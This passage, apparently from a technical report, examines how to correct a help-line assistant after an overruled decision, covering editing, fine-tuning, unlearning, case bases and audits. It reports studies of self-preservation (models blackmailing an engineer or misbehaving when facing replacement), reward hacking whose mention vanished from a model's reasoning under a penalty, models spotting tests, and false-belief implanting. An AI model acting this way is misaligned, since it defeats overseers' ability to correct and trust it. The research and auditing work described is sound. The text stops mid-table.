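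The poor result for ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that the version used in *CounterMoral* trains only on the last token, or word fragment, of the answer. They used it to try to change 1,000 facts in each of three newer models, and it changed almost none. Another version, FT-M, changed 41% to 80% of the facts when it finished each one before starting the next. When it went through the whole set repeatedly, as ordinary training does, it changed nearly 100%. The models trained this second way also gave the new answer to 35% to 92% of rewordings, although they had trained on only one wording of each fact.

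A perfect score on the exact wording may also overstate how well an edit works in real use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edits to Llama-2-7B-chat with the usual scoring method and with one closer to real use. On one set of questions, switching to the second method lowered ROME's success rate from 95.5% to 58.5% on the exact wording and from 74.4% to 41.1% on rewordings. FT-M's rate fell from 100% to 61.1% on the exact wording, so the problem isn't limited to ROME.

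The best evidence from a larger model concerns facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without asking about it, such as writing the code for a smart oven. AlphaEdit, a newer editing method than ROME, mostly failed these tests. It often implanted one aspect of the fact but didn't produce a consistent belief.

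Training on documents worked much better. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 varied texts in which the fact was treated as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model trained on this mix usually applied the fact in its work. It also kept to most of the facts when told that its training had included something false, though not to those that plainly contradicted basic science.

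The oven test is the relevant one for the help line, because the panel wants the assistant to act on Ruling 31. Nobody seems to have repeated *CounterMoral* on a model from 2026, or checked how a model behaves after an edit to a real ruling. Until somebody does, fine-tuning on many varied cases is the safer choice.

### Teaching the reason as well as the answer

Training examples in which carers receive doses show the model what to do but leave it to infer why. Two experiments that Anthropic published in May 2026 suggest that stating the reason changes what a model learns.

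*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses misbehavior in fictional dilemmas, where a model might blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%.

They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction that made the model reason about openness, rules and human authority. They deleted this instruction before training. The model resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but now it explained its choice. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

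In a third data set, the user faced the dilemma instead, asking for advice about a tempting but improper shortcut, and Claude explained what the user should do and why. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the explained transcripts, and did better on a broader check of the model's conduct. The quality of the explanations mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment.

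These experiments concern broad conduct, whereas Ruling 31 settles one narrow question. The explained transcripts may also have been better than the first set in other ways, so the reasons may not account for the whole drop from 15% to 3%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separated the reasons for a preference from examples of it. They took two copies of Llama 3.1 8B before its chat training and trained them on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by different values. In one set, the reason was a liking for affordable things; in the other, it was a liking for American ones. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the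 conversations were the same, the documents must have caused the difference.

The same two stages also reduced misconduct in a test where the model, working as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced. Training on documents and then on example conversations lowered the rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, lowered it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With far more of those conversations, though, Qwen3-32B did about equally well without the documents.

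Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with adding narrower ones. All versions of the guidance contained the same five rules. One version added explanations, and another added narrower rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with narrower rules.

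### Would a taught reason reach the teacher?

If the model learns the reason for Ruling 31, which is that anyone may read the leaflet, it might also give a teacher the dose printed on a pupil's inhaler leaflet. If it instead learns to trust family carers, it has no reason to help the teacher, and Ruling 15 is at risk.

The cheese experiment makes this plausible, but the assistant's situation is harder in two ways. First, Li and colleagues tested their models on subjects where fine-tuning had taught them nothing that conflicted with the reasons. The assistant has trained on Ruling 19, so it has seen a refusal in almost exactly the teacher's case. Second, Li and colleagues taught the reasons before any chat training, but the assistant has already had its chat training. This second difference may matter less, because Slocum and colleagues taught new facts to a finished chat model with documents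 alone.

A direct test would be easy to set up. The developer would fine-tune two copies of the assistant on the same carers' requests, giving each copy a different reason. Both copies would then answer a teacher who wants the dose on the inhaler leaflet and a carer who wants her father's prescription record. If the reasons generalize as hoped, the copy that learned "anybody may read the leaflet" should help the teacher and refuse the carer. There seems to be no published test of whether the reason for overruling one ruling also leads a model to overrule a later one it has learned.

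In the meantime, the developer should teach the reason but not rely on it. Once a reviewer has decided the teacher's case again, the developer can add the new decision to the training data as a separate example, and should remove the old refusal.

### Generating new examples from a changed rule

Hundreds of examples for every overruling would be a lot of work for a small team. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Specalign*, automated it by generating the training data from the text of the rules. Applied to the help line, their method would run like this:

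1. A program selects 8 to 13 rules, among them Rulings 31 and 15.
2. One model writes a request designed to make a second model break a rule, and the second model replies.
3. A third model judges the reply. If it breaks a rule, for instance by refusing a carer the printed dose, it becomes the rejected answer y_l.
4. The assistant answers the same request with the rules in its input, and that reply becomes the preferred answer y_w.
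5. The developer fine-tunes the assistant on these pairs with DPO, together with some ordinary examples.

Wang and colleagues built ten sets of rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and generated between 277 and 720 pairs for each. Each pair cost about 4 cents, so the data for a set cost roughly $11 to $28. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance with the rules rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests on one of the tests.

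Cheap data would let the developer respond to each overruling within days. But Wang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model for every set of rules. Overruling requires changing a model that has already learned one version of a rule so that it follows a contrary version, and they did not test this.

The fourth step also limits what the method can teach, because the assistant writes the preferred answer with the rules in its input. If it misreads Ruling 31 there, it will learn the misreading. When it reads the ruling correctly, retrieving the ruling from a case base would produce the same answer without training, so the training is useful mainly for requests where the search misses the ruling.

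### Detachable corrections

A later panel can restore a record from the archive if it disagrees with the removal. Some corrections to a model's behaviour are equally easy to withdraw because the developer stores them separately from the main weights.

Unloading a LoRA adapter trained on Ruling 31, for instance, leaves the main weights exactly as they were. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, compared this with changing the main weights directly in two small Qwen2.5 models. He measured recovery as

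RF = 1 − D(original, recovered) / D(original, adapted)

where D measures how far the probabilities that two models give to their outputs differ. RF is 1 if the original behaviour returns completely and 0 if none of it does. Unloading an adapter gave 1, and direct changes to the weights gave 0.

Both scores follow from the set-up. Konduru kept no copy of the weights he changed, so the "recovered" model was still the adapted one and the fraction was 1. A developer who saves a copy can restore it just as exactly. The practical advantage of an adapter is that the developer can remove one correction and keep the others, whereas restoring an old copy also undoes everything the model has learned since. That advantage shrinks if the developer later trains the model with the adapter loaded, because the main weights then adjust to it.

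In this example, Ruling 12 is in the main weights, so the new adapter trained on Ruling 31 only counteracts it, and unloading that adapter restores the refusals. If Ruling 12 had its own adapter, the developer could replace that adapter with one trained on Ruling 31, and unloading the replacement would not bring the refusals back.

SERAC, which scored 0.75 on reworded actions in *CounterMoral*, keeps corrections as text. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built it from a list of edits and two small additional models. One of these, g, estimates the probability that a request x falls within the scope of an edit z. The other, h, answers the request as the edit directs. If z\* is the edit with the highest probability, the system's answer is

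h(z\*, x) if g(z\*, x) ≥ 0.5, and the main model's own answer otherwise.

A chatbot that had said it loved bananas began to call them too sweet after it was given the edit "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative". Deleting the edit would bring the old opinion back.

For the help line, the edit would be Ruling 31, and SERAC would work much like a case base with a stricter search. A plain similarity search always returns its nearest records, even when none fits, while SERAC can classify a request as outside the scope of every edit. The weak point is that h, a small model, would write the reply to the carer. With a capable assistant, the help line could keep the scope test but have the main model read Ruling 31 and answer. The correction would then be in the case base, while Ruling 12 would remain in the weights and could shape the answer whenever g wrongly classifies a carer's request as out of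 scope.

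## Effects on rulings that should stand

A correction can make the help line give every carer the printed dose and still fail by changing answers that should stand. Overruling Ruling 12 should change the answer to the same request when it is reworded, and to any request that the help line refused only because of that ruling. It should not change the answer to a similar request that the help line refuses for a separate reason, such as the confidentiality of the prescription record.

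Similar wording is a poor guide to which answers should change. "How many tablets a day does the leaflet allow?" and "How many tablets a day did the doctor allow?" differ by a few words, but Ruling 31 covers the first and Ruling 15 the second. The teacher's request about an inhaler looks less like the carer's, yet Ruling 12 was the help line's only reason for refusing it.

### A test set for the help line

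The help line can turn this scope into a small test set. In this example, the reviewers have decided the teacher's case again and now allow her the dose printed on the inhaler's leaflet. The table compares the correct answers with those the assistant gives after two faulty corrections: a narrow one, which teaches it the new answer only for the original wording, and a wide one, which teaches it to trust anyone who asks about another person's medicine.

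| Request | Correct answer | Too narrow | Too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer, dose on leaflet, original wording | Dose | Dose | Dose |
| Carer, same request in other words | Dose | Refusal | Dose |
| Son, dose on his mother's leaflet | Dose | Refusal | Dose |
| Teacher, dose on inhaler leaflet (Ruling 19) | Dose | Refusal | Dose |
| Carer, father's prescription record (Ruling 15) | Refusal | Refusal | Record disclosed |
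| Neighbour, dose on the prescription (Ruling 22) | Refusal | Refusal | Dose disclosed |

The wide correction changed all four answers that should change, but kept neither of the two that should stay the same. The narrow correction changed only one of the four and kept both of the others. These results need separate figures because the wide correction scores higher on a single average, with four of six answers right against three, even though the assistant with that correction gives away the father's prescription record.

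### Two studies of edited judgements

ROME's edits in *CounterMoral* were too narrow, since they seldom carried over to reworded actions. Ripa and Davies also checked each edit for side effects using ten "neighbourhood prompts", which describe similar actions to which the old judgement should still apply. For example, an edit that makes "neglecting duties" an example of autonomy instead of irresponsibility should not do the same to other irresponsible acts.

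Ripa and Davies first counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same, but every method got an identical score. They then switched to

N = average of | p_after(y | x) − p_before(y | x) |

where x is a neighbouring prompt and p is the probability the model gives to the judgement word y. The average was 0.0004 for ROME, 0.0009 for low-rank fine-tuning and 0.0027 for examples placed in the model's input. Taken at face value, the edits had almost no side effects, but Ripa and Davies call both the measure and the prompts limited. If a word starts with a probability of 0.002, N cannot exceed 0.002 when the word disappears altogether.

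Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much wider effects. They collected 1,001 short moral scenarios from ten datasets. In one, a student discussing a group project can give her teammates credit or exaggerate her own part. They scored a model's answers after a single edit and found that the edit could shift its moral accuracy across unrelated scenarios. ROME and a form of fine-tuning generally caused larger shifts than putting the edit in the model's input.

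General ability tests would not have revealed the problem. After ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, average scores on two tests of knowledge and two of reasoning changed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

Some of the moral shift may come from the edited model repeating one verdict regardless of the action, rather than from a change in how it judges actions. The datasets contain roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, so this repetition would pull the model's accuracy towards 50%.

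Ripa and Davies tracked the probability of one word on a few prompts, while Huang and colleagues scored judgements across whole datasets. The two studies also used different models and edits, so the difference in measures may not fully explain their disagreement.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the measure matters, because it measures the same edited model both ways. The study used ROME to change ten facts in Llama 3 8B. On standard personality questions, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" hardly changed. In longer answers, however, the edited model often drifted off topic to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, probably because the edits included facts such as Albania's capital. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

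To find these differences, Pope and colleagues had one language model read pairs of answers and propose how the two versions differed. Another model then used each proposal to judge which version had written unseen answers. On average, 41 of 135 proposals passed this test on the personality prompts and 37 of 50 on prompts about people and groups. The differences were modest. On the personality prompts, the successful proposals scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

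For the help line, measuring the change in the probability of "refuse" is therefore not enough. A person or another model has to read the assistant's full replies to requests near Ruling 15.

### Removing one kind of refusal

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to removing Ruling 12 while keeping Ruling 15, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They collected a model's refusals on one topic, used the unlearning method NPO to make those refusals less likely, and then measured how often the model refused on seven topics. The table gives some of the refusal rates for Mistral 7B when the target was a broad category called "safety". Ideally, only the rate in the first row would fall.

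| Topic | Before | Unlearning | Unlearning with retained examples | Fine-tuning with retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% | 27.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% | 99.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 96.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% | 53.1% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 43.0% |

Unlearning alone cut privacy refusals by about two thirds, although none of the training was about privacy. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%.

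For the last two columns, the training also included refusals from the other topics and some harmless requests. This helped, but after unlearning the model still refused far less often on privacy and bias than it had originally. Fine-tuning on direct answers to the target requests, with the same kind of retained examples, preserved the other refusals better but overshot, raising cybersecurity refusals from 67% to 99%. Similarly, a developer who adds too many examples of Ruling 15 could end up with an assistant that refuses relatives more often than before.

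The spread of the damage depended on the target topic. When Mushtaq and colleagues removed Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity instead, safety refusals fell from 94% to 64% but privacy refusals stayed at 28%. This was partly foreseeable from the model's internal activity before any unlearning. Activity on cybersecurity prompts overlapped mainly with activity on safety prompts, while activity on safety prompts overlapped with activity on every other topic. The developer could make the same comparison between requests under Rulings 12 and 15 before training, although two target topics are too few to show that overlap reliably predicts damage.

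A model's average performance on everything it should retain can hide damage to the material most similar to what the developer removed. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) showed this with image classifiers. After unlearning one class of images with many of the methods, the classifiers still had high overall accuracy on the remaining classes, but they lost more accuracy on the 2%, 5% and 10% of remaining images that most resembled the removed class.

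Ha and colleagues also devised a measure of this damage that needs no retained images. It takes an image from the class to be forgotten and alters it slightly, moving it towards the border with another class. Suppose the class to be forgotten is "cat", and the original model gives the altered image a probability of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Removing "cat" and rescaling the rest gives 0.67 for dog and 0.33 for fox. If the unlearned model instead gives 0.3 for dog and 0.7 for fox, the difference counts as damage. Adding a penalty for this difference during unlearning reduced the damage.

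The help line could do something similar with text by changing the carer's request a few words at a time until it becomes a request for the prescription record. The assistant should switch from answering to refusing at the point where the requested information is no longer public.

### Narrow training and general conduct

Training on examples of the right answer avoids some problems of unlearning, but it can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 harmless-looking examples. One set contained 50 answers to workplace questions that tended to explain individual complaints in structural terms. Training on it moved the model's answers on unrelated topics to the left, about 90% as far as training on 200 openly left-leaning answers about economics did. In the economics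 experiments, answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

Graham and colleagues also compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on them, which is close to the choice between a case base and weights. They gave the original model five of the training examples in its prompt. This produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had produced on new economics questions, but much less on unrelated topics. The comparison is not quite fair, since the fine-tuned model had seen up to 200 examples, but it suggests that text in the prompt can achieve much of the intended change with fewer side effects.

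Rewriting the same economics answers in an ordinary chatbot tone reduced the spread, as did mixing in an equal number of general examples. Even with the general examples, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and differed from the original on all ten unrelated topics.

Training the help line's assistant on several hundred replies in which relatives get what they ask for could make it less careful in general. The original training on Ruling 12 may also have had side effects, such as making the assistant curt with relatives who ask about opening hours. Training on Ruling 31 might leave those side effects in place, and nobody checking doses would think to look for them.

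The best-known example of this spread is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The apparent purpose of an example therefore affects how far its lesson spreads, which is another reason to include "anybody may read the leaflet" in the training examples for Ruling 31.

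Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that developers can often avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. Across 12 open models, broad misconduct appeared late in training, after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task. In a second experiment with medical training, stopping early kept the effects from spreading to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. But the spread was harder to separate from the intended lesson when their subjects were close. Early stopping may therefore protect the assistant's general conduct better than it protects Ruling 15.

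### Side effects that wait for a trigger

A model can also contain a link between two behaviours that doesn't show until someone trains one of them. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (*Behavioral Couplings*, 2026) created such links deliberately. They trained two models on documents about invented characters who each have two habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After this training, neither model showed the second habit of any character.

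Hahm and colleagues then trained the models on the first habit alone. The second habit now appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. It did not appear in models trained without the documents. Training on a different habit, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced the second habit in at most 10% of answers.

Links between behaviors could also form chains. When a further set of documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training on the rubber-duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. No document mentioned both the duck style and whisky, so reading the documents one at a time would not have revealed the connection.

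At the help line, the training data might include stories about an old-fashioned family pharmacist who tells relatives the usual dose and also reads them the patient's file. Before the overruling, the assistant would pass every test of Ruling 15. Training on Ruling 31 could then lead it to read out files as well as give the usual dose. Real documents would seldom link two habits as strongly as the experiment's documents did, because those presented the paired habits as marks of a single character and there were a thousand of them for each pair.

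Unlearning the second habit beforehand prevented it from appearing at all, but the developer has to know about the link first. When Hahm and colleagues merely instructed the model to adopt the first habit, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. A developer can therefore look for a link before training by putting Ruling 31 in the prompt and checking the answers under Ruling 15. A clean result does not prove that training is safe, since Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning could cause shifts that examples in the prompt had not.

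The prompt experiment also means that a case base does not fully protect the help line from links in the weights, because retrieving Ruling 31 puts it in the prompt, where it could have the same effect.

### Side effects in a case base

Deleting a record affects a more predictable set of requests. If a search returns the *k* most similar records, deleting Record 12 can change the results only for requests that had Record 12 among their *k*. For every other request, the model receives the same text as before. The help line can run the search on its past requests with and without the record, then read the requests whose results differ. This check can't narrow the review after a change to the weights, because the model uses them to answer every request.

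When the results change, the next most similar record moves up, and it may be a poor fit. For example, a store holds only Rulings 12, 15 and 19, with the vectors from the earlier calculations, and each search returns two records. A carer asks for her father's prescription record, and the vector for her request matches Ruling 15's.

| Record | Cosine with the request | Returned before the overruling | Returned afterwards |
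|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling 15: prescription record | 25 / 25 = 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Ruling 19: teacher, pupil's inhaler | 30 / 35 = 0.86 | Yes | Withdrawn |
| Ruling 12: carer, dose on leaflet | 9 / 25 = 0.36 | No | Withdrawn |
| Ruling 31: panel's decision | 9 / 25 = 0.36 | Not yet made | Yes |

Before the overruling, the search gave the model two refusals, but now it gives one refusal and one disclosure, Ruling 31. That ruling has no bearing on prescription records and appears only because the search has to return two results. The harm is probably small, since Yao and colleagues found that past decisions had much less influence when they concerned a different request. A minimum score of, say, 0.5 would keep Ruling 31 out of this search.

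Automated editing is more dangerous. *StaleBench* tests memory stores on 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rode for. In one method, ERASE, a program finds the five stored facts most similar to each new fact as it arrives, and a language model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five.

In a test on 150 of the facts, Qwen2.5 14B kept entries 1,395 times, rewrote them 88 times and deleted them 147 times. Some of the deleted entries were about people or organisations that the new fact did not mention. For 13.3% of the facts, the search results no longer contained any version, old or new. The larger GLM-4.6 did much better with the same method, and its top search result was up to date for 95.3% of the facts.

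The same error could easily happen at the help line. When Ruling 31 arrives, the search for similar records will probably return Ruling 15, and a model has to determine whether Ruling 15 is still valid. If it wrongly infers that the panel now lets relatives have medical information, it deletes the only record that protects the father's file.

A simpler program without a language model also caused retrieval errors. If a stored fact's similarity to a new one exceeded a set threshold, the program treated the stored fact as an older version and overwrote it. The top search result then concerned the wrong fact in 6.8% of searches, compared with 0.6% for a store that kept everything, probably because some unrelated facts had overwritten each other.

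Keeping old records can also make a model less accurate. *StaleBench* compared two stores that returned the same top result for all 468 questions, but one also returned old versions of the fact below it. Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. In this case, adding the year to each entry repaired the harm, and the model scored 98.3% with both stores.

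Marking an entry as invalid instead of deleting it makes a mistake recoverable, if the search uses the mark. Graphiti marked most of the replaced facts correctly, but its default search ignored the marks, and its top result was up to date for only 34.7% of facts. Ranking valid entries first raised this to 83.3%. An automated editor at the help line should therefore only propose changes, and a reviewer should approve each one before the program moves a record to the archive.

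### Finding and undoing the damage

A mistaken deletion in a case base is easy to find if the help line keeps daily copies. Comparing two copies shows every record added, changed or removed, so a reviewer can see that Ruling 15 is missing. Comparing two sets of weights produces millions or billions of changed numbers, which don't show the developer which replies have changed.

Even a large developer with many tests can overlook a side effect for some time. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No failing test or unusual training figure pointed to the cause, and the habit became obvious only over several generations of models. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality,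 which had accidentally rewarded such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward.

Goblins are conspicuous, and millions of people were using the models. If an assistant disclosed a prescription record to one relative in fifty, the disclosures would be harder to notice, because the replies would look helpful and the relatives would have no reason to complain.

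Damage in the weights usually leaves some protection in place. In Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment, the model still refused some privacy requests after unlearning. But deleting Ruling 15 from a case base can remove all protection at once if Record 15 is the only text that tells the assistant to keep prescription records confidential. The help line can reduce this risk by also putting the rule in its written policy, which the assistant sees with every request.

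The case base is easier to repair, because the help line can restore Record 15 and leave Ruling 31 in force. Reloading the model's old weights would restore Ruling 15 but also undo the correction. Training the current weights on more examples of Ruling 15 may preserve both, but the developer then has to repeat the tests for side effects.

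## Testing whether the old ruling still influences behaviour

Suppose the developer has fine-tuned the assistant on Ruling 31, and the help line has moved Record 12 to its archive. A month later, the assistant refuses a carer who asks for the printed dose. This refusal alone doesn't show that Ruling 12 still influences the assistant. Even if the assistant gave a run of correct answers, the old ruling could still affect its responses to requests that nobody has tried.

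### Influence as a difference between two systems

A usable definition of influence compares the corrected assistant with a reference assistant. For a request *q*,

influence(*q*) = P(corrected assistant refuses *q*) − P(reference assistant refuses *q*)

These are probabilities because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers.

The right assistant to compare against depends on the panel's aim. The auditor needs one that never had Ruling 12 to check an erasure, and one that received only Ruling 31 to check an overruling. Suppose the corrected assistant refuses 5% of carers, an assistant with neither ruling would refuse 40%, and one with only Ruling 31 would refuse 1%. Compared with the assistant that had neither ruling, the corrected one looks free of the old refusals. But the panel overruled Ruling 12, so the relevant comparison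 is with the assistant that received only Ruling 31, and the corrected assistant's refusal rate is still 4 percentage points too high.

The auditor should compare the two assistants request by request, because in an average, extra refusals for sons could cancel out missing refusals for neighbours. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to common tests of unlearning, since a model can match the overall accuracy of a retrained one and still treat individual examples differently.

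Unlearning researchers have a formal version of the erasure standard, which Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, set out. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so repeating it gives a slightly different model each time. The standard therefore compares two distributions of models. Let *M* be a model after unlearning and *A* a model retrained without the unwanted examples. For every set *T* of models,

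e^(−ε) (Pr[*A* in *T*] − δ) ≤ Pr[*M* in *T*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*A* in *T*] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the two distributions must be, and if both are zero they must be identical. For example, *T* could be the set of all models that usually refuse a particular carer. If 20% of retrained models would be in that set, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the share of unlearned models in it must be between 17% and 23%. A developer would turn this into a standard for overruling by letting *A* be a model trained on examples of Ruling 31 instead of Ruling 12.

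Mathematicians can prove that some unlearning methods meet the standard, but Hsu and colleagues note that the proofs rely on assumptions about training that may not hold for complex models. Without a proof, someone has to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one by experiment. Developers seldom have a retrained model, since they use unlearning to avoid retraining, and if they had one, they could simply use it. Outsiders have even less access, and Naderloui and colleagues argue that questioning only the unlearned model can't show how close it is to a retrained one.

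The help line's developer may be able to afford one such comparison by repeating the fine-tuning done since March. The developer would also learn how well the cheaper correction had worked before using it for other rulings.

With a case base, the comparison requires no training. The help line copies the store, removes Ruling 12 and its dependants from the copy, adds Ruling 31 and runs the same model with each store. If both searches return the same text for a request, the model receives the same input and its answer probabilities are the same, so the changes to the store have no effect on that request. The auditor needs to compare answers only where the retrieved texts differ.

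Even this reference is partly guesswork, because nobody knows how the reviewers would have decided the teacher's case if Ruling 12 had never existed. Saleh and colleagues avoided this problem in *AfterDeleteBench* by inventing both histories.

### Trial questions

Without a reference, an auditor can still put carers' requests to the assistant and count the refusals. Suppose there are none in *n* requests. If the true refusal rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

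(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

With 300 cases and no refusals, the bound is 1%. An assistant that refused one carer in a hundred would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. If 20,000 carers a year ask for a printed dose, a perfect test result is compatible with up to 200 wrongful refusals a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a refusal. A single refusal among 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

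The calculation holds only if the test cases are independent of one another and drawn at random from the requests that will arrive. Suppose a language model produced the 300 cases by rewording ten basic requests. If the assistant treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the auditor effectively has ten cases, and the bound is 26%.

Even a random sample can miss a failure that mostly affects one kind of request. If 2% of carers ask how many tablets Dad can have in a day, 300 random cases will include about six of them. Six correct answers are compatible with a refusal rate of up to 39% in that group. This doesn't contradict the overall bound, since 39% of 2% is only 0.8% of all carers, but a carer who words her request that way could still have a 39% chance of being refused. The auditor should include many more of the requests that the correction is likely to miss and report a separate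 refusal rate for each kind.

The result also covers only what the auditor counted. Telling three hundred carers the dose doesn't show how the assistant treats teachers, or rule out a milder effect, such as giving the figure but telling each carer that her father ought to have called himself.

Slightly changing a test case can reveal influence that the original test case misses. Hsu and colleagues made very small alterations to images that image classifiers had unlearned. For more than 7% of the forgotten images in one standard collection, the unlearned model was more likely than a retrained one to recognise the altered versions. They call this residual knowledge. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that two models that meet the formal standard can agree on an image but disagree on slightly altered versions of it. The 7% figure doesn't carry over to the help line, because words don't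 change as smoothly as pixels, but an auditor can still make small changes to the requests that the developer used to train Ruling 12.

Testing on random examples also tends to underestimate how much a model retains of the examples it learned best. In the usual test, a tester receives an example that the model either unlearned or never saw, and has to guess which. Naderloui and colleagues chose examples that were especially likely to leave traces. After one unlearning method based on gradient ascent, their test identified up to 54% of the targeted word sequences, with a false alarm rate of 1%. An auditor of the help line should likewise start with the relatives and medicines that came up most often in the training examples for Ruling 12.

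If the corrected assistant still refuses some carers, comparing it with the reference assistant shows whether it refuses too often. For instance, the corrected assistant might refuse 15 of 300 carers, while the reference assistant, trained only on Ruling 31, might refuse 3. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

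### Audits by outsiders

*SpecEval* (2025) describes a test of this kind on 16 commercial models from six developers. The test used 2,360 prompts generated from the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their own models, and other language models judged the replies.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describes a more demanding audit. It divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An AI agent then pressed the models to break the rules over several turns of conversation, and a second search looked for failures in single replies. Rule-breaking fell with each generation. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate was 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it was 11.7% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and the severity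 of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale.

These rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter a violation, because the agent chose its scenarios to provoke one. A pharmacy would also want to examine the remaining kinds of failure, which included invented figures stated with false precision.

An outsider can't tell from the audit whether the models improved because the developer trained them on the specification, because they became better in general, or because they recognised the scenarios as tests. The same doubt would apply to a new version of the help line's assistant that refuses fewer carers. If general improvement explains the drop in refusals, Ruling 12 could still be pushing some answers towards refusal. If the assistant recognises tests, it may refuse real carers more often than the auditor's invented ones. The help line can reduce this last risk by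 sending test requests through the live system in the wording of real past ones, so that nothing marks them as tests.

The developer can separate the explanations more easily because it can train two copies of the same model, one with the examples of Ruling 31 and one without, and give both the same requests.

### What a model writes about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can search it for "Ruling 12" and "she is not the patient". If neither phrase appears, the old ruling may have lost its effect, but it could also still influence the answer without being mentioned.

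Google has published a case in which this inference would have failed. A model learned to take shortcuts, which earned it high scores in training without doing the task properly. A penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The details are in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

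| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
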